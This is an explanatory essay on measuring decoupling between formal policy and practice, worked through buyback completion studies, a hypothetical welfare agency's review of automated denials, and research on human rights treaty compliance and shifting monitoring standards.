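# Measuring the gap between formal policy and organizational practice

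## What the gap is and what would count as measuring it

A formal policy is a rule, program, commitment or review step that an organization has adopted in writing. Practice is what the organization's people do, whether or not the policy describes it. The two often differ, and sociologists, economists, lawyers and auditors have tried to measure the gap in schooling, pollution control, hiring and policing. More recently, they have studied agencies that promise that a person will check a computer system's output.

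A welfare agency's rulebook might require a caseworker to review every automated benefit denial. This rule can fail in three ways. It fails in execution if the review never takes place, because the software sends the denial letter and nobody opens the file. The review lacks substance if the caseworker does not have the time, information or authority that the policy presupposes. They might spend only eight seconds on the file, lack the applicant's documents, or have no power to reverse the decision. The review's effect is the difference between the actual outcomes and what they would have been without it. Even a careful review by a caseworker with full authority has no effect if exactly the same people lose their benefits as would have lost them anyway.

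Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. A log of completed reviews may be enough to establish execution but nearly useless for judging substance. A count of reversed denials is an imperfect measure of effect. If caseworkers reverse nothing, the software may have made no mistakes, or the caseworkers may have missed all of them. If they reverse many denials, some of the reversals may be mistakes. A review can also have an effect without any reversals, when the team that runs the software sets it more cautiously because somebody will look at the results. Measuring effect requires a comparison with similar cases that weren't reviewed, and agencies have little reason to maintain such a group.

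### Where the idea comes from

In the 1970s most organization theorists treated formal structure (the chart of offices, the programs, the written goals) as the means by which organizations coordinate their work. They assumed that people more or less followed it, though a good deal of fieldwork suggested otherwise. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many rules and departments because society expects a proper organization to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves. For example, a No Smoking sign helps protect an organization from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule.

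Schools were one of their main examples. An American school district must conform to outside rules on teachers' credentials, the classification of pupils and the topics of study. But a mandated curriculum may not suit a school's pupils, and the authorities over a school may make incompatible demands. Close supervision would only record the mismatch. So, on this account, the district keeps the official standards in place, leaves teaching to the teachers and plays down measures of achievement. Meyer and Rowan contrasted schools with car makers. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit each automobile much more easily than they can a high school graduate.

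Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, a lasting separation between formal policy and practice. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of later research, describes it as superficial compliance, in which an organization adopts a new structure without necessarily adopting the practices that go with it. A related term is the ceremonial procedure, a step done mainly for show or for the record, with little bearing on the work it is supposed to govern. Meyer and Rowan expected inspection itself to become ceremonial.

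The 1977 article is theoretical. It includes no count of schools or classroom observation, and it closes with hypotheses for other people to test. Some of the cases came later, including Brunsson and Olsen's study of a radical reform at Swedish Rail, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson recount. Managers expected the reform to cause near chaos. It went through on paper, but to their surprise, the trains ran and the operational supervisors worked almost as before.

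*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the policy, perhaps faithfully, but doing so does little to advance its goal.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential than adopting a policy and then ignoring it, since pressure for accountability makes the latter harder. They also argue that means–ends decoupling complicates internal structures, makes reform endless, and diverts resources from the organization's core goals. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) uses an example from Michael Power's work on auditing, in which organizations set up special units to deal with their auditors. The audits take place, but at some distance from the main work.

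For the welfare agency, a missing or empty review is a policy–practice gap, while a careful review that corrects no errors may be a means–ends gap. An auditor who checks only compliance will miss the second kind. Reducing the first gap may also widen the second. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that the usual cures for non-compliance, concrete uniform rules and strong incentives, produce rigid policies that poorly fit complicated and varied conditions. His argument is conceptual and illustrated with voluntary sustainability standards, but it could plausibly apply here. If the agency requires ten minutes and a completed checklist for every denial, more reviews will look right, but the rule may keep a caseworker from spending an hour on the one file that needs it.

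### Why the gap is hard to measure

The most obvious difficulty is that the organization writes the records. A caseworker can click "reviewed" without having read the file. The theory also gives a reason to expect deliberate concealment. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that an organization that decouples has to avoid close inspection, or at least control how it happens, because it would lose the legitimacy it was after if it were exposed. Meyer and Rowan thought that in such organizations data on technical performance are "eliminated or rendered invisible", and that accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often go along with this. Missing records are therefore some evidence of decoupling, but weak evidence, since plenty of honest organizations keep bad records.

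Researchers who interview people instead of reading files face a similar problem. Bromley and colleagues drew a random sample of nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed the leaders of 200 of them. When asked whether they produced a strategy or planning document, 93 said they had one or were writing their first. The researchers could obtain only a limited number of these documents, and what directors called a strategic plan varied greatly. The figure of 93 is therefore a sound count of leaders who answered yes, but a much less reliable count of organizations that plan.

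Selection bias is error that arises because those who adopt a policy already differ from those who do not. Suppose ten counties volunteer to have caseworkers review automated denials, and these counties have fewer wrongful denials than the rest. The review may have caused the difference, or the counties that volunteered may already have had the most careful staff. The bias can also run in the other direction. Wijen cites scholars who suspect that voluntary sustainability standards attract poor performers. Early and late adopters can differ too. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report a study by Westphal and Zajac of long-term pay plans for chief executives, in which firms that adopted late, under outside pressure and not from any need of their own, were less likely to put the plans into effect than early adopters. A study of only the early adopters would have overestimated how often firms put the plans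 into effect.

People also change their behavior when they are measured or watched, which is called reactivity. For example, a caseworker who learns that the agency will time reviews this week might leave each file open longer, which raises the average review time even if the caseworker reads no more than usual. Measuring secretly avoids this but raises ethical and legal problems.

The last and perhaps deepest difficulty is that there is often no independent standard against which to measure practice. To know whether a caseworker was right to uphold a denial, an auditor has to know whether the applicant was eligible, and the best record of that may be the file the same agency compiled. Wijen calls a setting opaque when observers struggle to identify what people are doing, connect it to outcomes and measure the results. He suggests that opacity may explain why studies of sustainability standards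 disagree, with some finding a positive impact and others a modest one, none or a negative correlation. More data of the same kind might not settle that disagreement.

### The simplest measure

Where a promise comes with a number, the arithmetic is short:

gap = 1 − (practice ÷ promise)

A company that announces a $100 million share buyback and buys $80 million has a gap of 0.2. The gap is 0 if the company buys the full amount and 1 if it buys nothing.

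Even with good data, the size of the gap depends on what counts as practice. Suppose the welfare agency issues 1,000 automated denials in a month, and caseworkers mark 900 of them as reviewed but open the applicant's documents in only 300. Counting the cases marked as reviewed gives a gap of 0.1, which measures execution. Counting the cases where caseworkers opened the documents gives a gap of 0.7, which is a rough proxy for substance. The formula cannot measure effect, because the policy promises no particular number of reversals to divide by. This is one reason not to treat an override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the human reviewer changes, as a gap.

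The ratio also doesn't show which cases went unreviewed. If the 100 unreviewed denials are a random tenth of the total, 0.1 is a fair description. But if they are the files with foreign documents or confusing medical histories, the agency has skipped the cases where review matters most, and 0.1 understates the gap. When a program has no end date, the ratio can't show whether a half-finished program is a broken promise or just a slow one. The formula also doesn't work for promises that set a ceiling. It would count a factory that emits half the pollution its permit allows as having kept half its promise, when the factory has fully complied with the limit.

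The formula doesn't work for a promise that has no quantity, such as "We are committed to meaningful human oversight", because there is no denominator. A researcher can supply one by scoring the organization on a scale, such as from 0 for no oversight to 5 for full oversight, and sometimes this is the best anyone can do. But the size of the gap then depends partly on the scale, and a researcher who uses a different defensible scale may get a different number.

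The formula also breaks down when an organization has a practice but no formal policy promising it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing in a nationwide panel of American law enforcement agencies. Agencies that used these practices more were more likely to have a formal policy on them, but the link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. Desai attributes this to agencies avoiding writing down what they already do, to keep expectations low and stay free to stop. The ratio is undefined when the promise is zero, even though policy and practice plainly differ.

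### A gap is not proof of bad faith

A large gap between policy and practice is sometimes a lie, but not always. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) tried to distinguish the two cases in 17 multinational corporations with policies on corporate social responsibility. They grouped the firms into pairs and triads matched on industry and size, so that they could compare firms that carried out their policies with similar firms that did so only in part. They then conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions.

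Crilly and colleagues found two routes to decoupling. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about what happened inside the firm, they responded deliberately, and whether they faked compliance depended on how they saw their own interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the response was more muddled, and much depended on whether managers agreed about what outsiders expected of them. When managers disagreed, different parts of a firm could respond differently without anyone having decided to deceive. The study cannot show how common either route is, because the firms were chosen for their differences in implementation. It does show that a researcher who has found a gap still has to find out how it came about.

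Lack of capacity is a frequent answer. In *Institutional Pressures and Organizational Capacity* (2012), a study of nonprofits under pressure to measure their own outcomes, those with written rules and specialist staff were better able to put the practice in place. The arithmetic at the welfare agency could be just as dull. Five caseworkers with 160 working hours a month each have 48,000 minutes between them, and if the software issues 40,000 denials, that leaves a little over a minute per file. Nobody need have intended a sham. (A director who wrote the rule with those staffing figures on the desk is in a different position.)

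The rule itself may be at fault. Barnhizer, in *The Implementation Gap*, notes that laws and policies are often poorly designed and that their makers sometimes sabotage them during drafting, in which case the legislators are acting in bad faith, not the people who fail to comply. Departing from a rule can also be good judgment. A conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, as Meyer and Rowan observed, and a caseworker who skips the full review for an applicant who has withdrawn the claim has done nothing wrong. Meyer and Rowan even said that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", since it may be the best way to get people to make an awkward arrangement work. That seems too generous when the public relies on the check, because a person who loses benefits based on a review that never happened has been harmed, whatever anyone intended.

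### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the gap with several kinds of evidence:

- Public records in pairs, such as announcements set against later transactions, or treaty commitments set against scores of what governments did. These work best on execution.
- Back-checks, in which someone independent repeats a measurement to test the person who first reported it.
- Audit studies, in which researchers pose as applicants or customers and record how staff treat them.
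- Direct observation of people at work, which can get close to substance and is badly exposed to reactivity.
- System logs of override rates and review times. They are cheap and plentiful, but the organization under study usually owns them.
- Experiments, and quasi-experiments that exploit a cutoff, a rule change or an accident that assigns cases almost as if at random. These give the most direct evidence on effect.
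- Planted test cases, which have a known right answer and go into a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches the error.

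## Announced and completed share buybacks

In a share buyback, a company spends cash on its own stock, which leaves the remaining shareholders with a larger part of a smaller company. The board of directors usually approves a written plan first, and the company releases parts of it to the press. The plan gives a reason for the buyback and typically states how many shares the company may buy and how it will pay for them, but it does not include a schedule. The company may end up buying all of those shares, a few or none.

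Buybacks are convenient for studying decoupling because a company promises to buy a number of shares, which a researcher can compare with the number it bought. Westphal and Zajac (2001) made this comparison for several hundred American companies in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*. Most earlier research on decoupling consisted of case studies, which could show that it happened but not where it was more likely.

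In the late 1980s, pension funds and other large investors pressed executives to show that they answered to shareholders. A buyback plan looked like a good response because buybacks give shareholders spare cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. But managers who wanted to keep the cash could announce a plan and then not buy back any shares.

### Measuring completion

The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac took their data from a commercial database, checked them against news reports, and followed each plan for five years after adoption. For each year they calculated:

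yearly completion = shares repurchased that year ÷ shares available for repurchase under the plan that year

Suppose an invented firm, Harlow Tools, announces a plan to buy 10 million shares. It buys 2 million in the first year, so its completion for that year is 0.20. If "available" means shares not yet bought, 8 million remain, and buying 1 million in the second year gives a completion of 0.125. Harlow then buys nothing for three years. Its average yearly completion over the five years is 0.065, but it has bought 30% of what it announced, so the gap for the whole plan is 0.7.

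The actual average was 0.09 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over five years that comes to very roughly 40% of a plan (45% if the 0.09 is a fraction of the full plan, 38% if it is a fraction of the shares still to be bought). The article also reports an average gap of 0.57 for plans that companies had adopted in the preceding ten years, which means they had bought 43% of the planned shares, consistent with this estimate.

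### Correcting for who adopts a plan

Studies of buyback completion are open to selection bias because they can include only companies that adopted a buyback plan. Suppose that powerful chief executives, whose boards rarely challenge them, adopt plans only when investors are very angry. Those who adopted plans would then be under unusual pressure, which might also make their companies buy back more shares. In that case, comparing only companies with plans would understate how much a powerful chief executive reduces completion.

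Westphal and Zajac used a correction named after the economist James Heckman. In its textbook form it has two equations:

adoption: a company adopts a plan if aZ + u > 0

completion: C = bX + e, observed only for companies that adopt

Z and X are characteristics the researcher has measured, such as company size and the chief executive's power, and u and e stand for everything unmeasured. If u and e are correlated, e does not average zero among adopters, and an ordinary regression gives the wrong b. Heckman's solution is to estimate that average and include it in the regression. If u and e follow a joint normal distribution, and u has a standard deviation of 1, then:

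average of e among adopters = c × λ, where λ = φ(aZ) ÷ Φ(aZ)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at aZ, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it, and c is a constant that depends on how closely u and e are related. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Estimate the chance of adoption using all companies, including those that never adopted a plan.
2. Use the result to calculate λ for each company that did adopt.
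3. Regress completion on the measured characteristics and λ, using adopters only.

λ is large when adoption looked unlikely. If the first equation gives Harlow a 5% chance of adopting a plan and it adopts one anyway, something unmeasured probably pushed it, perhaps an angry letter from a pension fund. λ stands in for that push.

Westphal and Zajac changed the first step because a company can adopt several plans. They fitted an event history model, which estimates the chance of adoption in each year, to 2,652 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). They then used the resulting hazard rate in the second step.

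The correction is most reliable when some variable affects adoption but does not directly affect completion. The first step added two variables, the time since the company's last plan and the number of plans it had adopted in the past ten years. Both could easily affect completion too, since a company that announces a plan every year may never need to finish one. The correction also does not account for why some companies have powerful chief executives, and those reasons might affect buybacks as well.

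### What predicted low completion

Westphal and Zajac combined four measures into an index of the chief executive's power over the board: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what proportion of directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. For each company, they also calculated the average buyback gap at other companies that shared a director with it or were linked to it through a financial institution's board.

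They did the same for long-term incentive plans, which reward executives if the company meets profit targets over several years. The main results were:

| Predictor | Change in yearly completion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's power (per unit of the index) | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Buyback gap at companies sharing a director | −0.020 | 0.007 |
| Buyback gap at companies linked through a financial institution | −0.016 | 0.008 |
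| Incentive-plan gap at companies sharing a director | −0.018 | 0.007 |
| Incentive-plan gap at companies linked through a financial institution | −0.007 | 0.006 |
| The company's own earlier buyback gap | −0.008 | 0.005 |
| The company's own earlier incentive-plan gap | −0.010 | 0.005 |

Companies completed less of their announced buybacks when they shared directors with firms that had not completed theirs. A company that shared directors with firms that had bought none of their announced shares completed 2 percentage points less per year than one that shared directors with firms that had bought all of them. In a model that let this difference vary with the chief executive's power, it grew to about 3.5 points when that power was one unit above average. Westphal and Zajac argue that executives learn through shared directors that they can announce a plan without carrying it out, and that powerful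 executives are freer to do so. The difference may also arise because directors tend to sit on the boards of similar companies. The study controls for industry, size and finances, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Westphal and Zajac wrote that political factors inside the company predict decoupling "strongly", but the coefficient is small. A one-unit increase in the power index, about one standard deviation, is associated with a drop in completion of 0.4 points a year from an average of 9, or about 2 points over five years. The simple correlation between power and completion, −0.22, would imply a drop of about 3 points a year. The controls and the estimation method may explain the difference, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

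Companies in which institutional investors held more of the stock also completed less of their buyback plans, although this link weakened in the fullest model. These investors had been demanding such plans.

### Incentive plans and the stock market

Westphal and Zajac had found similar behavior in executive pay in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). They studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number were likely to adopt incentive plans and use them little or not at all. This was especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. In the buyback article, they reported that 54% of the plans resulted in no grants.

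Investors responded favorably to announcements of incentive plans even when companies never used the plans. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined 197 adoptions of such plans, of which 102 (52%) led to no grants. Over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement to shareholders, share prices rose beyond what the movement of comparable stocks would predict, by an average of 2.13% for the unused plans and 1.85% for the others. Both groups still showed gains about a year later.

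The wording of the announcement made more difference. For plans that were never used, the two-day gain was 2.83% when the company explained that the plan would align executives' interests with those of shareholders, and 1.37% when it did not. Investors had some chance to notice that a plan was not being used, because companies that used their plans announced the first grants in the same document as the plan. Companies with unused plans were also less likely to separate the roles of chief executive and board chair afterwards, so an unused plan may have helped to prevent a real reform.

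### Is an unfinished buyback a broken promise?

Many finance scholars treat a buyback plan as an option, which gives the company the right to buy shares but no duty to do so. Suppose Harlow's board authorizes the buyback of 10 million shares when the price is $40 and the directors believe each share is worth $50. If the price rises to $55, buying more would overpay the sellers at the expense of the remaining shareholders. Harlow should then stop buying, and its low completion rate would reflect good judgment. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2006), in *Share Repurchases as a Tool to Mislead Investors*, cite a theoretical model by Ikenberry and Vermaelen in which nearly every company should adopt such a cheap, flexible program.

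If companies treat plans as options, they should buy when their shares are cheap. In *Insider ownership, institutional ownership, and the timing of open market stock repurchases*, De Cesari, Espenlaub and colleagues (2009) found that American companies tended to buy after unusual price falls and before unusual rises. The pattern may be weaker at the largest companies. In *Do Firms Buy Their Stock at Bargain Prices?*, Ben-Rephael, Oded and Wohl (2011) found that smaller companies in the S&P 500 paid less than the average market price, but large ones did not. Westphal and Zajac, who also studied fairly large companies, found no link between plan completion and the previous year's stock return, though an annual figure could easily miss purchases timed to the month.

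In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Choubdaran Varnosfaderani found that companies that completed little of their buyback programs went on to beat analysts' forecasts in the next two years. Regulation can also slow purchases. A U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission rule protects companies from some charges of price manipulation if, among other conditions, they keep daily purchases within 25% of recent average trading volume. Macey (2026) argues in *Market Manipulation, Shareholder Heterogeneity and Stock Repurchases* that the rule significantly hinders buybacks.

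A low average completion rate is therefore weak evidence of decoupling. Westphal and Zajac's finding that companies with powerful chief executives buy back less stock is better evidence, because the option interpretation does not obviously explain it.

Chan and colleagues looked for deception more directly, in 7,725 buyback programs that American companies announced between 1980 and 2000. They could not observe intent, so they looked for companies whose managers seemed desperate to raise the share price. Their indicator was accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported earnings from cash flow. They estimated a company's normal accruals from its sales growth, property and equipment, and treated anything above that level as a sign that managers were inflating earnings.

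In the first year, companies generally bought 58% to 60% of the amount they intended to buy. The fifth of companies with the most aggressive accounting bought about 54%. Share prices rose by just over 2% on announcement for both the most and the least aggressive groups. Over the next four years, the least aggressive group beat comparable stocks by 36.9%, while the most aggressive group beat them by 7.8%, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

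The difference in completion is real but small. The suspect companies still bought about half of what they had announced, so a completion rate alone would not have identified them. *Share repurchases as a potential tool to mislead investors* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2010), the published version, concludes that only a limited number of managers may have used buybacks to mislead. Ikenberry called the evidence circumstantial and said that "there can be no smoking gun" in a University of Illinois press release, *Study*.

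Asking managers about the gap helps only a little. For *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, Baker, Veit and Powell surveyed finance executives at 642 companies in 2000 and received replies from 218. Of those who answered the question, 28.7% said that their own company had bought fewer shares than it announced at some time since 1995, while 38.6% said that companies frequently announce more than they intend to buy. An SEC attorney told the researchers that this practice is fraud, and executives may well be franker about other companies than about their own.

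### Compulsory disclosure

Westphal and Zajac's average of 9% a year is far below the 58% to 60% that Chan and colleagues found for the first year alone. The studies used different samples and different records. Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose how many shares they had bought, so researchers had to estimate purchases or rely on what companies volunteered. Chan and colleagues used the amount companies spent on redeeming stock, which tends to overstate buybacks. A commercial database like the one Westphal and Zajac used may lack purchases that companies never publicized, which would make the gap between announced and completed buybacks look too large.

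In December 2003, an SEC rule began requiring companies to report every quarter how many shares they had bought in each month, the average price, and how much they could still buy under the plan. In *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases*, Simkovic (2009) used these reports to follow 365 programs announced in 2004. After 20 months, companies had completed 80.3% of a program on average, compared with 62.6% in an older study of programs from 1981 to 1990. LeCompte's summary of Simkovic's results, *Increased Reliability for Buyback Announcements?*, reports that the share of programs finished within 20 months rose from 41% to 60%.

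Some of that rise may come from better measurement. The older study inferred purchases from falls in the number of shares outstanding, which understates them when a company also issues shares to employees. But Simkovic notes that another older study, whose method tends to overstate purchases, also found substantially lower completion than in 2004.

Missing data are a more serious problem. Simkovic dropped 91 announcements because the companies' filings were unavailable or lacked the required figures. If none of those companies bought any shares, average completion in 2004 would be only about 64%. That is an extreme assumption, but a company that had bought nothing might have been more likely to leave out the table.

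Bonaime (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, also found higher completion rates after the rule, along with fewer and slightly smaller plans. Companies appear to have narrowed the gap partly by promising less. Share prices rose more when buybacks were announced than they had before the rule, which suggests that investors found the plans more credible. Bonaime warns that wider economic trends could have contributed to these changes, because the rule applied to all companies at once.

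In 2023 the SEC adopted a stricter rule that would have required companies to report each day's purchases in their quarterly filings, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *PubCo Insight*. A federal appeals court struck it down that December, so companies still have to report only monthly figures, under the 2003 rule. Monthly figures are enough to calculate a completion rate, but daily figures would have made it easier to check whether companies stop buying when the price rises, as the option reading predicts.

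## Human rights treaties and the yardstick that moved

Compliance with a human rights treaty is harder to measure than completion of a buyback. A government that ratifies the UN Convention against Torture promises not to torture anyone, but governments do not publish counts of the people they torture. Researchers therefore use reports by outside monitors to score each country's conduct on a scale, then test whether countries that ratify treaties score better. Early studies found that they scored no better, or even worse. After a political scientist corrected the scale for changes in how monitors report, the correlation between ratification of the torture convention and better conduct went from negative to positive.

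### Ratification and repression

Six core UN treaties cover racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, and the rights of children. UN committees gather information on compliance but cannot punish governments that violate the treaties. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

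The legal scholar Oona Hathaway produced one of the first large studies in 2002. As Chilton and Posner (2018) recount in *Treaties and Human Rights*, she examined 166 countries over roughly forty years. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and ratifying several of the treaties seemed to be associated with worse ones.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year on a scale from 5, where torture and political imprisonment are rare, to 1, where terror reaches the whole population. The scores came mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports, with Amnesty International's reports as a second source. They also counted how many of the six treaties each state had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organizations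 its citizens belonged to, as a measure of its ties to international civil society.

They analyzed the scores with an ordered probit, a regression for outcomes that come in ranked levels. It assumes a continuous index behind the five levels and estimates the cutoffs that divide one level from the next. In their main model:

index = 1.46 × last year's score − 0.069 × treaties ratified + 0.0003 × memberships + controls + error

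The controls were national income, trade, democracy and population. Because the equation also includes last year's score, the treaty coefficient compares states that had similar scores the year before. Each extra treaty was associated with a slightly worse score, and each extra membership with a slightly better one. On these rounded figures, about 230 memberships would offset one treaty, and the average state had 495.

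For an otherwise average autocracy with a typical number of memberships, the model predicts a 28% chance of widespread repression (level 3) if the state has ratified no treaties and 42% if it has ratified all six. If the state has ratified none, moving from no memberships to a high number lowers the predicted chance from 32% to 24%.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called the treaty result "radical decoupling". They argued that a repressive government can use ratification as cover, because ratifying makes it look legitimate without exposing it to enforcement. Campaigners can then use the same treaties to embarrass the government into behaving better. But the regression cannot show that ratification made anything worse, because, as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledged, some governments may have ratified while their repression was already increasing for other reasons.

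The treaty result also depended on the choice of model. In a model that gave each year its own baseline and left out last year's score, the treaty coefficient halved to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, while the result for memberships held up. A yearly baseline absorbs anything that shifts every country's score at once, so part of the apparent harm from treaties may have come from a change over time common to all countries.

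Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui considered whether monitors write more about a country after it ratifies a treaty. For 14 countries that had ratified the torture convention, they counted the words about torture in State Department reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. They concluded that there was no systematic increase, but in their own table the torture section grew in 11 of the 14 countries between the first and last of these reports, and its median length rose from 164 words to 407. They noted that reports tend to be longer where abuse is worse, so the growth could reflect more torture, but it could also reflect more thorough reporting.

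### Why the same conduct could score worse

In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that the scores had drifted because monitors had become stricter. They had better information and more local organizations to supply it, and they counted more kinds of mistreatment as abuse. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear, but Amnesty International did not document this until 1976 because its early work focused on political prisoners. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously considered only inhuman and degrading treatment.

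The State Department's report on Guatemala had 329 words on torture in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. One widely used dataset rates torture there as frequent in 1981, less than frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have become more common again, or coders may just have found more evidence of it in the longer 2001 report. The monitors do not revise their old reports, so a researcher who compares 1981 with 2001 is comparing reports written to different standards.

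The people who turn reports into scores could also have changed how they apply the scale. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) tested both possibilities in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*. Their machine-learning analysis of the reports' text found substantial evidence of bias in the scores over time. An experiment on the coders found no sign that they were the cause, so the researchers concluded that the bias enters through monitoring and reporting. A back-check of the coding therefore can't rule out bias in the scores. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's two coders agreed about 90% of the time, but even if they had agreed every time, their scores would still reflect any change in how monitors wrote the reports.

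### Estimating what nobody can observe

Fariss's solution was a latent variable model, which estimates something nobody can observe from several imperfect indicators of it. Here the unobserved quantity is a country's true respect for the right not to be killed, tortured, made to disappear or imprisoned for political reasons. If low scores mean more abuse, the model is:

chance that a source gives a score of k or lower = F(α − βθ)

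- θ is the country's true respect for these rights that year.
- β is how closely the source tracks θ.
- α is the source's threshold for a score of k. A higher α makes a bad score more likely for the same conduct.
- F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability.

Earlier measures implicitly kept α the same every year. Fariss let it vary for the eight indicators coded from monitors' reports. He kept it fixed for five indicators of extreme events such as genocide, mass killing and political executions. The compilers of those records update them when new evidence appears, and mass killings are harder to miss than torture.

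The fixed indicators are essential. In the invented example below, β is 1 for both sources. The torture threshold rises from −1 to 1 as monitors become stricter, while the mass-killing threshold stays at −3.

| | Early year | Later year, same conduct | Later year, better conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True respect (θ) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Torture threshold (α) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a "frequent torture" score | 27% | 73% | 27% |
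| Chance of a recorded mass killing | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

If the country's conduct stays the same, its chance of the worst torture score rises from 27% to 73%. If its conduct improves by 2 units, the chance stays at 27%, and a researcher who looked only at torture scores would see no change. The model can distinguish real improvement from stagnation because mass killings fall.

Fariss fitted both versions to 9,267 country-years between 1949 and 2010. Average respect for human rights looked roughly flat over the last 35 years with fixed thresholds, but with movable thresholds it deteriorated until the late 1970s and then improved. The version with movable thresholds also fitted the data better, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

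Six of the eight report-based indicators showed drift. The exceptions were a measure of political imprisonment, which Amnesty had monitored from the start, and a torture measure that covered only 1995 to 2005. The model could have found drift in all eight, so these exceptions are somewhat reassuring.

### How the treaty result changed

More countries have ratified human rights treaties in later years, when monitors also applied stricter standards. Suppose a country's true respect for human rights rises by 0.5 after it ratifies a treaty, but the standard tightens by the equivalent of 0.8. Its measured respect then falls by 0.3, and the treaty looks harmful.

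Fariss ran the same regression twice for the torture convention, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's respect for rights. Ratification was associated with less respect when he used the fixed-threshold scores and with more when he used the corrected scores. The evidence that the two coefficients differ is strong (p < 0.004), but the evidence that the new one is above zero is much weaker (p < 0.098, which misses the usual 5% cutoff). In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss reported a positive relationship for UN human rights treaties more generally, which held across different measures and models.

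A positive correlation does not mean that treaties work. Fariss noted that the regression was not designed to establish causes, and that governments that already respected rights may have been more likely to ratify. Chilton and Posner used Fariss's corrected scores to show that respect for rights began to improve in the 1970s, before any country had ratified the torture convention. Because ratification and respect for rights both rose over time, they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

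Chilton and Posner estimated the relationship for three treaties with five kinds of regression and found no robust link. They then assigned fictitious ratifications to countries at random and reran the analysis many times. The positive results from the real ratifications were within the range that the random ones produced. They used simple models and did not claim to refute any particular study, but their results make it hard to credit the treaties with the improvement. The corrected scale undermines the claim that ratification makes repression worse, but it does not show that ratification reduces it.

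### The dispute over the correction

David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the report-based datasets, and Mikhail Filippov rejected Fariss's conclusion. They argued that the model relied on stringent assumptions and, in words Fariss quotes, "heavily weighted rare incidents of mass killings such as genocide". In the appendix to *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss answered that both versions of the model treat the event records exactly the same way. The correction changes only α, not the weight β, and only for the report-based indicators.

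This answers the complaint about weights as stated, but once most of the report-based thresholds can move, the long-run trend depends heavily on the sources with fixed thresholds. The model also assumes that a single underlying quantity drives every kind of repression. If governments killed fewer people but tortured as many as before, steady torture scores could lead the model to estimate, wrongly, that monitors had become stricter. Fariss found the same pattern in versions that relaxed the assumption that different abuses are related only through that quantity.

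The event records are also thinner in later years. Three of the original five end between 1982 and 1988, leaving two for most of the period of improvement. Fariss's later version adds a record of state-sponsored mass killing from 1946 to 2015. He also notes that the uncorrected scores for political imprisonment and disappearances improved, while those for extrajudicial killing stayed flat. The imprisonment scores are probably the best evidence outside the event records, because that indicator showed no drift. Arnon and colleagues' text analysis separately supports the claim that the reports changed. Together, these findings make some real improvement likely, though its estimated size depends on the model.

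Which standard to use also depends on what is being measured. A fixed standard is right for judging whether governments treat people better than they did in 1980. But if courts now read a ban on torture more broadly, a government can improve its conduct without narrowing the gap between policy and practice, because its obligations have also grown.

The standard can also become more lenient. In 2025 the State Department shortened its human rights reports. If the shorter reports leave out abuses that earlier ones would have included, countries will score better without having changed. Fariss's model could correct for a cut that affected all countries equally, as long as other sources continued as before. It could not correct for a cut that favored only American allies, because it gives every country the same threshold in a given year. The Political Terror Scale dataset scores State Department,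 Amnesty and Human Rights Watch reports separately, so researchers could check the effect of the 2025 change by looking for countries whose State Department scores improved while the other two did not.

### A lottery for scrutiny

Governments also report on themselves to the UN committees that oversee the treaties. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, note that recent research links this reporting to better practices. They document four ways it might help: by persuading officials, by teaching governments and building their capacity, by giving domestic campaigners something to organize around, and by developing the law. But governments have some choice about whether to report and how diligently, so selection bias could explain the link.

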